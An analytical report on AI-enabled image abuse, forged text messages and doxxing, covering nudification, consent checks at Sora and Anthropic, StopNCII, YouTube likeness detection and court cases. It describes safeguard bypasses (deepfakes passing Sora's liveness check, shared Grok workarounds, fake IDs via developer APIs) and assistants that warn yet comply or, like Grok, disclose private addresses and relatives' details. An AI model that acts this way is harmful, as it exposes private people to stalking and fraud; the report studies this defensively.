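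Cost is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Sellers on MrDeepFakes asked an average of $87.50 for a custom video, but Cui and colleagues cite nudification services that charge as little as six cents an image. An article from USENIX, a computing association, describes research on twenty such websites, most of which pay commissions of up to 50% to people who bring in customers. These sites take little skill to use, so an assistant's refusal may delay someone who already knows of one by only a few minutes.

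A refusal can also make things worse for a particular target if the user turns to the board instead, because strangers there receive her photograph and perhaps her name. An assistant would have returned the image only to the user.

Refusing still seems worthwhile, even if it stops only a minority of the people who ask, because few honest users need a sexual image of an identifiable acquaintance. The trade-off is much harder for home addresses, which many people have good reasons to look up.

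### The technologies behind the images

An assistant is one of many technologies people use to make and spread these images. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) drew on more than a hundred sources to map eleven types of technology and group them into five roles.

| Role | Technologies | Example of pressure or intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets, AI models, apps and websites that run them | X limited Grok's image generation |
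| Distribution | Social networks, messaging services, dedicated sites | US law requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours |
| Discovery | Deepfake communities, search engines, advertising platforms, app stores | Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store |
| Infrastructure | Sites that host models and code, cloud and other service providers | A provider's withdrawal closed MrDeepFakes |
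| Payment | Card companies and other payment processors | 47 state attorneys general asked payment companies to stop serving sellers |

The researchers tested the map on five news headlines about Grok from January 2026. Besides Grok and X, the headlines involved app stores, which supplied the software, and a Telegram group that shared ways to get around Grok's limits.

Image models of real people can stay available after a site bans them. Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 models built to depict particular people, most of them women, on Civitai, a site where people share image models. These had been downloaded nearly 15 million times. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) counts 321 deepfake requests on the site's bounty market, of which 289 targeted women. In 2025 Civitai banned models of real people. According to reporting that Ding and colleagues cite,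 users then copied more than 5,000 of them to another host, Hugging Face. Cui and colleagues found that 63% of the explicit models on an archive popular with the 4chan board had disappeared from their original host at least once but were still available.

Even a ban that worked perfectly would mainly protect celebrities. Of the explicit models on the board that users had built to depict one person, 98.6% depicted famous women. Building such a model used to take about 20 photographs, which are easy to find for an actress. Newer tools need only one photograph and no special model, so any tool that accepts an uploaded picture and does not refuse the request puts private people at risk. This includes assistants that edit photographs, which is another reason for them to refuse.

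Lawmakers have mostly targeted individual offenders. Ding and colleagues found that only five of the 63 state laws they reviewed explicitly cover technology companies. The researchers recommend studying how an intervention in one part of the system affects the others, for example whether Civitai's ban reduced the number of nudification apps.

### Altering photographs in advance

People can also try to protect a photograph before they post it. Several research groups have developed software that adds noise too faint for a viewer to notice, which is meant to make an AI model's edits fail. In *BODYBENCH*, Qiwei, Magid and colleagues (2026) tested four of these methods against nudification. To avoid making sexual images of real people, they generated pictures of 648 clothed adults who do not exist.

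They tested edits that replace a selected area of a photograph and leave the rest unchanged. They scored each result from 0 to 1, where 1 means that software detected no nudity or exposed skin. Unprotected pictures scored 0.489 in the basic test, because the editing model often failed even without interference. One method, AdvPaint, raised the score to 0.951, but only when the attacker selected exactly the area the method was set up to protect. Its score fell as low as 0.283 as the two areas diverged, and someone posting a photograph cannot know which area a stranger will select.

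Three of the methods also made the face in the edited picture much harder for recognition software to match. That could reduce the harm, but a classmate may still recognise her.

Such methods had looked more promising in earlier tests because researchers typically asked a model to change the background, then measured how much the resulting pixels differed with and without protection. Qiwei and colleagues found almost no correlation between these pixel measures and whether a method prevented nudity. The edited version of a protected picture could differ greatly from that of an unprotected one and still show the person naked.

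Qiwei and colleagues used only one editing model, an early version of Stable Diffusion, so their scores do not show how the four methods would perform against current assistants. But the methods' developers had built and tested them against that model, which should have given the methods an advantage. Even a method that worked would protect only pictures that someone had treated before sharing, not photographs already online or on a former partner's phone.

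## Checking who is shown and who is asking

Models often get it wrong when they judge from a face whether someone is a celebrity, as the 4chan researchers found, and a face cannot show whether the person has agreed to anything. Some companies ask people to identify themselves instead. OpenAI checked the identity of people who wanted to appear in videos made with its Sora app, and Anthropic now checks the identity of some users of its assistant, Claude. The victims' service StopNCII and the video site YouTube let people register in advance, and the services then search for matching images or faces.

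### How Sora recorded consent

OpenAI released Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated videos, on 30 September 2025. Users who wanted to appear in videos first made a short recording in the app, which OpenAI used to verify their identity and capture their likeness. OpenAI called the result a "cameo", and later a "character".

According to NDTV, the app asked users to read out a short string of numbers, turn their head in different directions and record a clip of their voice. The numbers and movements served as a liveness check, which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. A printed photograph can't move, and an old video is unlikely to show the person reading the right numbers. Users also had to state aloud that they were not impersonating anyone. None of these steps required an identity document, so the recording linked a face and voice to an account without establishing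 a name.

The user then chose who could put the character in a video. OpenAI's *Characters* page lists four settings: only the user, people the user approves, mutual followers, or everyone. Users could also write their own conditions, such as no political content, or turn on a strict mode that limited embarrassing scenes and changes to their appearance.

Some of these controls arrived only after launch. 9to5Mac reported that users who agreed to let others use their likeness had almost no say over the result at first, and that people made videos of them expressing political views they opposed.

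Users could withdraw permission at any time. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), they could also see and delete every video that included their character, even drafts that other people had made. Deleting a video could not remove copies that someone had already saved outside the app. Most assistants offer no similar controls.

### Tests of the liveness check

Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, tried to enrol in Sora as other people. Its chief executive describes the test in *How We Bypassed Sora 2's Identity Safeguards in Under 24 Hours* (Colman). Staff used deepfakes of business leaders and entertainers made from public footage, and passed the identity check every time.

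Colman does not say how many attempts they made, and the company profits when other firms' checks look weak. But five successes out of five, for example, would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 55%, and even that rate is far too high for a check meant to establish consent.

OpenAI did not dispute the result when TIME asked about it. In *OpenAI's Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes*, Ostrovsky (2025) quotes a spokesperson who said the researchers had built "a sophisticated deepfake system" and that OpenAI was continually strengthening Sora against such misuse. Colman argues in the same article that a clever schoolchild could figure out the tools his company used.

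The test took place just after launch, so it does not show how well later versions worked. It also involved famous people, who appear in hours of public video. Most private individuals have less footage online, but a former partner may have plenty of videos of them saved on a phone.

### People who never enrolled

At launch, Sora was supposed to block videos of any real person who had not enrolled. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), a safety report on the underlying model, the company also restricted uploads of photographs showing realistic people. This default protected people who had never heard of Sora, but only if the system recognised that a request concerned a real person.

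Sora 2's safeguards sometimes failed even for celebrities. The actor Bryan Cranston's face and voice appeared in videos without his consent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens Sora 2 safeguards after Bryan Cranston's likeness appears without consent*. OpenAI called these videos "unintentional generations" and strengthened the safeguards.

Such a filter would be unlikely to catch a private woman's name, but the model could not produce her likeness from her name alone. A user would have to describe her closely or supply a picture, so the restriction on photographs was probably her main protection.

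OpenAI later relaxed its requirement for a recording by the person shown. Under *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), dated 23 March, users could turn photographs of family and friends into videos after stating that everyone shown had agreed. OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos than to those with characters, and even stricter filters to pictures of children. Enrolled users could see and delete videos of themselves, but OpenAI announced no way for people in uploaded photographs to do so.

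The filters could still catch some of the worst misuse. Before launch, OpenAI tested them with thousands of prompts designed to produce forbidden content. For sexual content that used someone's likeness, the filters caught 98.4% of unsafe videos and allowed 97.6% of harmless ones. These figures measure how well the filters recognised sexual content. They don't measure whether the person shown had consented, and a video of a fully clothed woman who had never agreed to appear could pass.

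On 24 March, the day after the date on the new rules, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the company would close Sora because it was using a lot of scarce computing power. The closure is therefore little evidence of whether consent recordings worked. The app and website closed on 26 April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* said that the version other companies could build into their own software would close on 24 September, and that OpenAI would permanently delete users' Sora data after any final chance to export it.

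### Identity checks on Claude

Anthropic's identity checks, which began in April 2026, verify the person asking. A user may have to complete a check when opening "certain capabilities", during routine checks of the platform, or for other safety and legal reasons, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. The user shows a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may also have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organisation must add its legal name, address and registration number. Persona, an outside identity-verification company, collects and holds the images.

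Anthropic has not said exactly which uses lead to an identity check, as the research firm Forrester pointed out in *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*. A new privacy policy, effective from 8 July, added that Anthropic may collect a facial geometry template, a set of measurements of the user's face. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) cites a spokesperson as saying that this applied only to a small group whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and that it would allow them to appeal. Anthropic's help page lists broader reasons for a check, so users cannot easily predict whether they will face one.

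One privacy objection is that an identity document reveals more than a company may need to know. A passport, for example, shows its holder's nationality. In October, Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported that Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, said they had lost their accounts after identity checks. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason.

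Users have also criticised how long Persona keeps data and its ties to Peter Thiel, who has invested in both companies. A leak of face measurements would be especially serious because people can't change their faces the way they can change a password. Anthropic says it does not train models on identity data or copy the images to its own systems, though it can view the records on Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal.

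Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher quoted by Ostrovsky, favours verified sign-ins for video tools because they make users accountable, but acknowledges that they also take away users' anonymity. Victims would lose anonymity too. A woman who wants help documenting her husband's threats may not want her passport linked to the conversation, and she may end the conversation if the assistant asks for it.

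### What a confirmed name leaves open

If a process server, a cousin and a former partner all wanted the same woman's address, all three could pass Anthropic's identity check, since each presumably has a valid ID. The company would then know their names, but not why they want the address or whether she wants any of them to have it.

Even if the company could look the name up in court records, it could miss a dangerous man who has no record yet. The check on organisations comes closer to establishing the purpose of a request, because a registered firm that delivers court papers has an ordinary reason to look for addresses. But the company still would not know who had hired the firm.

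Confirming the user's identity does not show that the person depicted has consented. If a man says his girlfriend has agreed to a picture of her, checking his passport makes him easier to find later, but it does not make his claim more likely to be true.

Identity checks can still deter abuse, much as LexisNexis deters subscribers from lying about why they want driver records. A user whose passport is on file has more to lose by lying, and a banned user may find it harder to return under another email address. The effect will be small if most users never face a check, or if the target never learns that the user relied on an assistant.

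### Registering an image

StopNCII lets adults register intimate images of themselves, including deepfakes, so that participating platforms can stop other people from posting them. SWGfL, a British charity, developed the service with Meta and runs it. In late 2025, SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* reported that the service had supported more than 785,000 cases. The participating platforms included Facebook, TikTok, Reddit and X.

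The user selects an image, and software on the user's device calculates a hash, a short code that identifies the file. Only the code leaves the device. Platforms compare it with the codes of newly uploaded files and review any match.

StopNCII identifies photographs with PDQ and PhotoDNA, which give similar-looking pictures similar codes. It identifies videos with MD5, where any change to the file produces an entirely different code. StopNCII's *FAQ* warns that a cropped or filtered photograph, or a shortened video, may escape detection and need a new registration.

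Generated images make this weakness worse. Running the same photograph through a nudification tool twice can produce two different pictures, and a code for one may not match the other. A woman cannot prevent this by registering the original photograph, because the service accepts only nude or sexual images. She also needs a copy of the image she wants to block, and the targets of 4chan's Adult Requests board seldom have one.

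StopNCII is easy for victims to use because they don't have to give it a passport or the picture itself. But it does not collect names, so it cannot check that the person registering an image is the person shown. Anyone could register a stranger's picture, but platforms review matches before acting, so a false registration should not get an ordinary holiday photograph removed.

### Registering a face

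YouTube's likeness detection searches for a person instead of a particular image, so it can find fakes that nobody has reported. YouTube began testing it with selected creators in 2025 and opened it to all adult creators in May 2026. According to Android Authority, YouTube counts almost any eligible adult user as a creator, so people do not need to be famous to enrol, but the feature is not available in every country. TikTok was testing a similar tool by July, as Priyadarshini (2026) reported in *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool*.

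To enrol, a person submits a government identity document and a short video of their face. YouTube turns the video and images from the person's own uploads into a template, which *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) describes as a mathematical representation of the face. YouTube then scans each new upload once for matching faces. It does not scan older videos, so the results will not include fakes posted before the person enrolled.

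The enrolled person reviews the matches and can ask YouTube to remove a video. YouTube doesn't grant every request, and considers factors such as whether the video is parody. Since August 2026, a person's claim can also block a video completely. The uploader can dispute the claim, and documented consent is one of the accepted grounds (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*). YouTube therefore considers consent only after someone has posted the video and the person shown has objected.

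Face matching requires much more sensitive data than image fingerprints do. YouTube keeps an enrolled person's face template, face video and legal name for up to three years after they last signed in, unless they leave the programme earlier. To find enrolled people, it also has to scan everyone else's face in new videos, including children's. YouTube says it discards those scans immediately and cannot use them to identify anyone who has not enrolled.

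In late 2025, critics objected that Google, which owns YouTube, could train AI on the enrolled faces, according to Biometric Update's *Google allows biometrics for YouTube likeness detection to be used in AI training*. A later YouTube help page says YouTube does not use this data to train Google's generative models without consent. Users can separately agree to let YouTube use the data to improve the detection system.

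False matches would become a problem if an assistant used a similar register to refuse requests automatically. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers' faces once in 10 million comparisons. About one photograph in 1,000 would match the wrong person if the register held 10,000 people, and nearly one in ten would if it held a million. YouTube can tolerate more false matches because the enrolled person looks at each match before filing a claim.

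### "This is me"

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a woman at a party, writes "this is me" and asks an assistant to change her clothes. The user may be the woman, or a former partner who kept the picture.

An assistant could check who is asking by comparing a live recording like Sora's with the photograph. If the faces match, the user is probably the woman, and her request is good evidence that she agrees. The check would wrongly reject some honest users, such as someone whose photograph is 20 years old. It also could not show whether someone was pressuring her to make the recording, which is one reason people need to be able to withdraw permission later.

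Anthropic's check would give the company the user's name and age but would not identify the person in the photograph. Persona can compare the user's selfie with an identity document, but Anthropic describes no comparison with pictures that users upload to Claude. If Anthropic added one, its check would work much like Sora's but would also verify the user's name. The user's age would not establish how old the woman was when the picture was taken, because an adult can upload a photograph of herself at 15.

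StopNCII would have no record of an ordinary party photograph. A match for an intimate picture would show that someone objected to its circulation, but the person now asking might be the woman who registered it.

If an assistant could check a photograph against a register of faces, a match with someone who had enrolled through a different account would give it good reason to doubt the user's claim that "this is me". Finding no match would not help it assess the claim, because most people have not enrolled.

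| Design | What it can establish | What remains unknown | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live recording, as in Sora | Whether the user is the woman shown | Whether someone is pressuring her | People who cannot or will not make a recording |
| Identity check, as at Anthropic | The user's name and age | Who is shown, whether she agrees, and the user's purpose | The woman shown, unless she is the user |
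| Image register, as at StopNCII | Whether someone has objected to this image | Who is asking, and whether the person who objected is the woman shown | People without a copy of the image, and those whose pictures are not intimate |
| Face register, as at YouTube | Whether the photograph appears to show an enrolled person | Whether she agrees to this edit | People who have not enrolled, including everyone under 18 |

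The default for people who have neither given nor refused permission may matter more than the accuracy of any check. Sora's original rule treated them as having refused, whereas an opt-out register treats them as having no objection. Refusal is the better default for private individuals, since few will enrol with every company that might receive their photograph, but it also blocks harmless pictures of relatives who have died or friends who would have been happy to appear.

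An assistant doesn't need to verify "this is me" for every edit. If a user wants to change a red coat to blue, a false claim does little harm, and requiring a passport would burden honest users more than it would protect anyone. But the claim alone should not be enough when a user asks to undress the woman in a photo, because the user could be a former partner and the edit could seriously harm her. A live recording would be better evidence, but Reality Defender's results suggest that a former partner might pass that check with a deepfake. Until such checks are harder to fool, the assistant should refuse the sexual edit even when the user may be telling the truth.

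## Fabricated text messages and a Florida arrest

Face checks and image registers can't help with a fake text message, because a screenshot usually identifies the sender only by a name or number at the top. In Florida, police jailed a nurse named Melissa Sims over a message she says she never sent. Commentators often cite her case as an example of AI-made evidence, although nobody has publicly shown that AI was involved.

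### The arrests and the verdict

In November 2024, Sims called the police to her home in Collier County during a dispute with her boyfriend. WFTV's *Woman jailed after alleged AI-generated text messages* cites a sheriff's report in which the boyfriend accused her of punching, scratching and kicking him. Sims says he had damaged the house and that she saw him slapping himself in the face. Deputies arrested her for battery, and a judge ordered her to have no contact with him.

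He later accused her of breaking that order by sending him an insulting text. Police arrested Sims again when she came to court for a hearing. WFTV places this second arrest weeks after the first, while *'No one verified the evidence'* (Pradelli and Mettendorf, 2026) places it several months later. Reports of her time in jail range from 24 hours to two days. The Naples Press, in an extract reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1379*, reports two nights in jail and two arrests, so the shorter figure may cover only one of the arrests.

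Sims's lawyer spent eight months contesting the charge of violating her bond before prosecutors dropped it. Sims refused a plea deal on the original battery charge, and a jury acquitted her in December 2025.

### What is known about the message

The arrests, the no-contact order, the dropped charge and the acquittal are not in dispute. Sims says her former boyfriend fabricated the message. He denies it, according to LaGrone's *AI-generated fake evidence is landing people in jail*, which tells the story without naming her.

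Sims's best evidence is the phone company's records, which she says proved that the message was not real. How much the records can show depends on the kind of message, because phone companies normally log ordinary texts but not messages sent through internet services such as WhatsApp. She also says a judge doubted that anyone would knowingly send a text that could get them arrested. Prosecutors may have dropped the charge because they shared that doubt, but dropping it did not establish that the message was fake. The jury's verdict did not establish this either, because the jury decided only whether she had committed battery.

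There is even less evidence of AI use. Sims told LaGrone that nobody could produce the text in its original form and that "everything was a screenshot". That is a good reason to distrust the message, but it doesn't show how someone might have made it. WFTV writes that investigators later determined the evidence may have been fabricated with AI, but it doesn't identify the investigators or describe any analysis. The AI Incident Database lists the AI system as unknown. It links to 21 reports, but many copy or comment on the same few stories, so the number adds little evidence.

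People were forging text messages before image generators could produce readable text. Berman recalls an American case from 2021, Rossbach v. Montefiore, in a commentary for EDRM, a legal technology group. An expert in that case showed that the plaintiff's iPhone 5 could not have displayed an emoji in her evidence of a harassing text.

Sims's case therefore can't show that an assistant made the message, or that a refusal would have prevented her arrest. But it does show that when a court has forbidden all contact, a forged message doesn't need to contain a threat, because sending any message would break the order. An assistant asked to make the message would not have had information about the order.

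In another Florida case, police had much better evidence that AI was involved. A woman falsely reported a burglary and rape and gave police a generated photograph of the supposed attacker. LaGrone reports that she admitted lying. De Boer's *AI Image Lands Woman in Jail for Fake Sex Assault Claim*, which appears to describe the same case, adds that police found the ChatGPT image in a deleted folder on a phone, dated days before the alleged crime. A similar search of the phone of Sims's former boyfriend might have settled whether he made the message, but the television reports on her case don't mention one.

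### Group chats in a California court

In Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield, a California housing dispute, the court examined suspected fakes in much more detail. The plaintiffs, who had no lawyer, asked Judge Victoria Kolakowski to rule for them without a trial. She came to suspect nine of their exhibits, and on 9 September 2025 she permanently dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had intentionally submitted false evidence.

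In her order, which Berman quotes at length, the judge is most definite about two videos of a supposed witness. The woman's face barely moved, the footage looped, and she did not match the same witness in a video the judge considered genuine. In another exhibit, someone had pasted a colour image of a man into a black-and-white picture from a doorbell camera.

Two exhibits were screenshots of group chats. The plaintiffs said one came from Instagram and the other from Zoom, but the menu bars seemed to belong to the same app. The lettering and spacing in the second also looked wrong. According to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025), the judge found that both were products of generative AI "or, at least, were materially altered". She had good reason to allow for alteration, since ordinary editing software could have caused the same flaws.

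One part of the judge's reasoning is less convincing. A plaintiff conceded that the videos involved AI but blamed the witness for supplying them. The judge rejected this partly because the file's metadata listed an iPhone 6 Plus, which is too old for Apple's AI features. The phone's age rules out those features, but not other software. The judge also suspected that someone had edited the metadata, which makes it weak evidence of what happened.

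The judge relied mainly on flaws she could see. She remained suspicious of four other exhibits, but wrote that the court lacked "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them. The plaintiffs contested her tentative ruling but did not attend the final hearing. TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony* reports that she refused in November to reconsider the dismissal.

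### What current image models will produce

A better forgery would have been easy to make within months. In *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* (February 2026), Heaton, Cleary and Navin published a fake group message from the Mendones case beside a version they had recreated with a popular consumer AI model. They don't name the model or say how many attempts they made, so the example proves that a model could produce such a forgery but not how often models refuse.

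In a larger test in 2026, AI or Not, a company that sells AI detection, used 16 image models to make fake identity documents and succeeded in 69 of 75 attempts (92%). Biometric Update's *16 major AI image models found vulnerable to synthetic ID generation* reports that no model refused every request. ChatGPT and Recraft v4 declined to make identity documents for children in their consumer apps but made them through their developer interfaces, which suggests that the refusals depended on safeguards in the apps.

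AI or Not used prompts that people were already sharing on X, so its 92% success rate does not represent a typical user's. The company also averaged fewer than five attempts per model, which is too few to rank the models.

Some assistants objected to a request but still carried it out. In a test of fake news graphics described by Notebookcheck, ChatGPT wrote that it could not help, then generated the image. Abrar, reporting for the Bangladeshi fact-checking outlet Dismislab, found that Claude edited the photograph and details on a national identity card while warning that forgery was illegal. The result contained many inconsistencies, and Claude refused to change the signature. A warning may deter some users, but it doesn't protect the person named in a forged document if the assistant still produces it.

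OpenAI reports much lower failure rates. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes tests of the company's safeguards using prompts designed to produce forbidden images. The main model's system showed a forbidden image in response to 1.09% of these prompts. The rate was 1.64% in the category closest to forged messages, which combines fabricated depictions of real people with religious satire, attempts to bypass safeguards and other material.

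OpenAI and AI or Not tested different versions of ChatGPT's image tool. AI or Not counted every fake identity document as a success for the forger, while OpenAI counted only images automatically labeled as violations. A chat screenshot that looked like a harmless film prop could therefore have counted as safe in OpenAI's test.

*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that journalists in China tested chat screenshots directly in April 2026, but their tests do not establish how reliably models produce them. None of these tests measures how often assistants agree to fake a message from a named private individual, which would be the most relevant figure for a case like Sims's.

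### Why fake messages are hard to spot

In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) found that publicly available models could imitate an identity document's appearance but not the structural details that forensic examiners check. A screenshot of a text message has no such details to get wrong, because it consists only of lettering, colours and a layout that millions of phones display.

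A forger can also edit a genuine screenshot. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026) includes this method, in which a model changes selected words and leaves the rest of the picture largely unchanged. A forger who edited a screenshot of a real Instagram chat would keep Instagram's own menu bar, avoiding one of the flaws the judge noticed in the Mendones case.

People do poorly at recognising generated evidence. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) showed 136 people genuine and generated pictures of things such as damaged goods and receipts. Participants were right 64.8% of the time overall, but about half the time on fakes from the two strongest generators, which is no better than guessing. Four AI models never mistook a genuine picture for a fake, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the fakes from the generator that was hardest to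 detect.

In *TextFake*, Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested 17 detection methods on 10,000 genuine and 10,000 generated images containing a lot of text, mostly screenshots. None of the methods reached 80% accuracy. The text seems to be part of the reason, since GPT-5.4 detected 55.5 percentage points more of one generator's fakes when they showed ordinary scenes instead of text. Many detectors look for faint irregularities in the pixels, which the sharp edges of letters can hide.

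Most images in the test came from news sites and forums or imitated them, so the results may differ for images of private chats. Those are unlikely to be easier to judge, though, because people often compress them or photograph them from another screen. Zhang and colleagues found that compression and the wavy patterns in photographs of screens brought detectors' accuracy closer to chance.

### Film props and false evidence

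Many people have good reasons to want a realistic fake message. A film crew needs a phone screen for a close-up, a novelist wants an illustration, and a designer has to show a client how a new chat app will look. A bank may want a sample scam text to train its staff. Any of these images could become false evidence if someone presented it to the police as genuine.

Almost every plausible name belongs to somebody, so a rule against using real names would be hard to apply. A scriptwriter's character called Emma Clarke shares her name with many real women, and the assistant can't tell whether the user has one of them in mind. A message may also show only a first name, or "Mum", which leaves no full name to check. A strict rule would block most fake messages made as film props, while a rule limited to names the model recognises would protect celebrities but not private individuals.

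Visibly fictional details work better for film and fiction. The assistant can invent the app's design and use a North American phone number reserved for fiction. Such details are less suitable for fraud training because staff need to see something close to what a criminal would send. Even then, the trainer can usually invent the customer and the bank.

A visible mark would be fine on a training slide but would spoil a film close-up. In a test that Notebookcheck describes, Microsoft's Copilot added a small "AI-Generated" label to the fake news graphics. A forger could remove any label that a film crew could remove.

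Provenance marks, which record where a file came from, hardly inconvenience honest users because they don't change how the picture looks. But they only help if someone checks them, and an officer who accepts a screenshot without asking to see the phone is unlikely to look for a hidden mark.

It would make sense for an assistant to use fictional details by default, add invisible marks to every image, and refuse when a user wants a message to pass as a real person's words. The user's stated purpose often matters more than the name. For example, "Make a text from Emma for my short film" is an ordinary request, unlike "make a text from my ex, Emma, that I can show the judge."

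The second user might be honest. For example, a woman might have lost real threats from her former partner when her phone broke. A realistic reconstruction of the messages could destroy her credibility in court, even if every word was accurate. The assistant should instead help her write a dated account, labelled as her recollection, and suggest that she look for backups. It should be equally careful with requests for text alone, since a false statement, such as an AI-written complaint to someone's employer, can do harm without a screenshot.

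### What survives a crop or a photograph

C2PA, an industry standard, attaches a signed record to a file showing how it was made and edited. A screenshot or a photograph of the screen is a new file without that record, and platforms may also remove the record when they convert an image. Google's SynthID slightly changes an image's pixels in a way that its software can recognise. These changes can carry over into a screenshot, but a crop leaves fewer pixels to check, and a photograph adds blur and glare. OpenAI uses both methods. Wu and colleagues advise organisations to test whether such signals survive the ways people actually send pictures.

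| Measure | Honest users it burdens most | After a crop | After a photograph of the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing real names | Writers whose characters share a real person's name | No image to crop | No image to photograph |
| Fictional app and phone number | Trainers who need a familiar design | App design remains, number may not | Both remain visible |
| Small label in a corner | Film-makers | Easily lost | Remains if it is in the frame |
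| Mark across the messages | Film-makers and designers | Remains | Remains |
| C2PA record | Almost nobody | May be lost | Lost |
| Invisible watermark | Almost nobody | May survive | Uncertain |

Even a visible mark can be edited out of an image, and Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) note that the marks on Sora's videos are easy to remove. They showed unmarked Sora videos to three chatbots, which failed to identify 78% to 95% of them as AI-generated. ChatGPT missed 92.5%, although OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and Sora.

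Ordinary editing software and many open models add no AI watermark, so a missing watermark is not evidence that a message is genuine. A watermark shows only that an AI tool processed the image, and the words in it may still be real. For example, a woman might ask an assistant to blur her child's name in a screenshot of a real threat. If the edited copy carried a watermark, the man who sent the threat could cite it as proof that she had invented the message. An assistant that edits screenshots should tell users to keep the original.

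### When genuine messages are called fake

Heaton and colleagues report that defence lawyers have begun to dismiss real recordings as AI fabrications, a tactic they call "the deepfake defense". William Matthewman, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, told LaGrone that jurors might come to distrust all audio and video, including legitimate recordings. Neither source gives figures on how often the tactic has succeeded. But a defendant can try it with almost no effort, and a victim who kept only screenshots may struggle to rebut it.

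Detection software could make this problem worse. The most accurate method that Zhang and colleagues tested caught 76.2% of fakes but also labelled 17.5% of genuine images as fake. If a court used it on 100 disputed screenshots, ten of them forged, it would flag about eight forgeries and 16 genuine messages, so two-thirds of the people whose screenshots it flagged would be honest. At its error rates, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would wrongly flag only about one genuine message but miss half the forgeries. Newer detectors may be more accurate, but a court would need to know their error rates on images like the one in dispute.

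Detectors can also give different results for the same picture. Rob D'Ovidio, who teaches AI forensics at Drexel University, ran a test for Pradelli and Mettendorf in which he put an AI-generated photograph through three well-known detectors. The detectors' estimates of the chance that it was synthetic ranged from 1% to 62%.

Users will probably ask assistants whether a message is real, sometimes hoping to discredit the person who received it. An assistant should not judge this from a screenshot alone. It can explain how to check the message on the original phone, look for the same conversation on the other person's device, and request records from the company that carried the message.

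### What courts can do

Existing law lets courts punish people who submit fakes. Judge Kolakowski relied on a California rule that requires parties to have evidence for what they file, according to DDG's *When Deepfakes Enter the Courtroom* (2025). She considered excluding only the false exhibits but concluded that other fakes might go unnoticed.

Heaton and colleagues also describe a proposed Rule of Evidence 707, which would hold machine-generated evidence to the reliability standards for expert testimony. It would be most useful when a party admits that a machine produced the evidence. A forger presents a fake text as an ordinary message, so the court first has to discover that a machine was involved. The National Center for State Courts has published separate guides for judges on acknowledged and unacknowledged AI evidence. Requiring a forensic investigation of every disputed screenshot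 would slow the courts and favour people who can afford experts.

Police arrested Sims long before her trial, so better rules for trials would not have kept her out of jail. Herbert Dixon, a senior judge in Washington, D.C., told Pradelli and Mettendorf that police and prosecutors need to check evidence more carefully before bringing charges. Waiting for phone company records could leave someone who is receiving real threats in danger. But an officer needs only a few minutes to ask to see the message on the recipient's phone, and a conversation in a working app is harder to fake than a picture of one.

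## Home addresses and dossiers: one newsroom test and two experiments

Accurate information, such as a home address, can put someone in danger, just as a fabricated message can do harm when people believe it. Assistants that search the web can find addresses and combine them with other facts into a dossier. In 2025 and 2026, journalists and researchers tested how readily assistants do this and how accurate the results are.

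### Futurism's test of Grok

In early December 2025, the technology news site Futurism asked the free web version of Grok for the addresses of 33 people who were not public figures. According to Harrison Dupré's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, ten answers contained the person's current home address, seven contained an old one, and another four included a correct work address. A dozen others gave somebody else's details, and Grok refused outright once. These counts add up to 34, not 33, and the article doesn't explain the difference.

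Ten out of 33 is 30%, but with so few names the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 47%. Futurism doesn't explain in the article how it chose the names. People with rare names are easier to find than people who share a name with hundreds of others, so a different list could have produced a very different result.

The wrong answers are dangerous too, because they could send someone looking for a former partner to a stranger's home. Grok often listed several people with similar names, each with a supposed home address, and asked for more information to narrow the search.

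Grok also gave much more than Futurism had asked for. Its answers frequently included phone numbers, email addresses and lists of relatives with their addresses, and one named several of the person's children. Giving these extra details is the easiest part of Grok's behaviour to fault. A process server rarely needs the children's names, so honest users would lose very little if Grok left them out.

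ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparable requests, citing privacy. Harrison Dupré doesn't say how many requests each received, so their refusal rates can't be calculated. All three can also search the web, which suggests that Grok's answers resulted more from xAI's choices than from any special ability.

xAI's terms of service prohibited users from violating a person's privacy. The company's published description of the model mentioned filters against harmful requests, but did not list requests for personal information among them. xAI therefore had a rule for users but apparently no working safeguard behind it. In a second test that week, *Elon Musk’s Grok Is Providing Extremely Detailed and Creepy Instructions for Stalking*, Grok declined to help a user meet an athlete at his private home but still gave information about the house and where he lived.

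The OECD's public list of AI incidents includes *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025), which treats the disclosures as actual harm rather than just a risk. Futurism's article doesn't describe anyone using an address from Grok to find a victim, so this classification counts the loss of privacy itself as the harm.

### Data brokers and later tests

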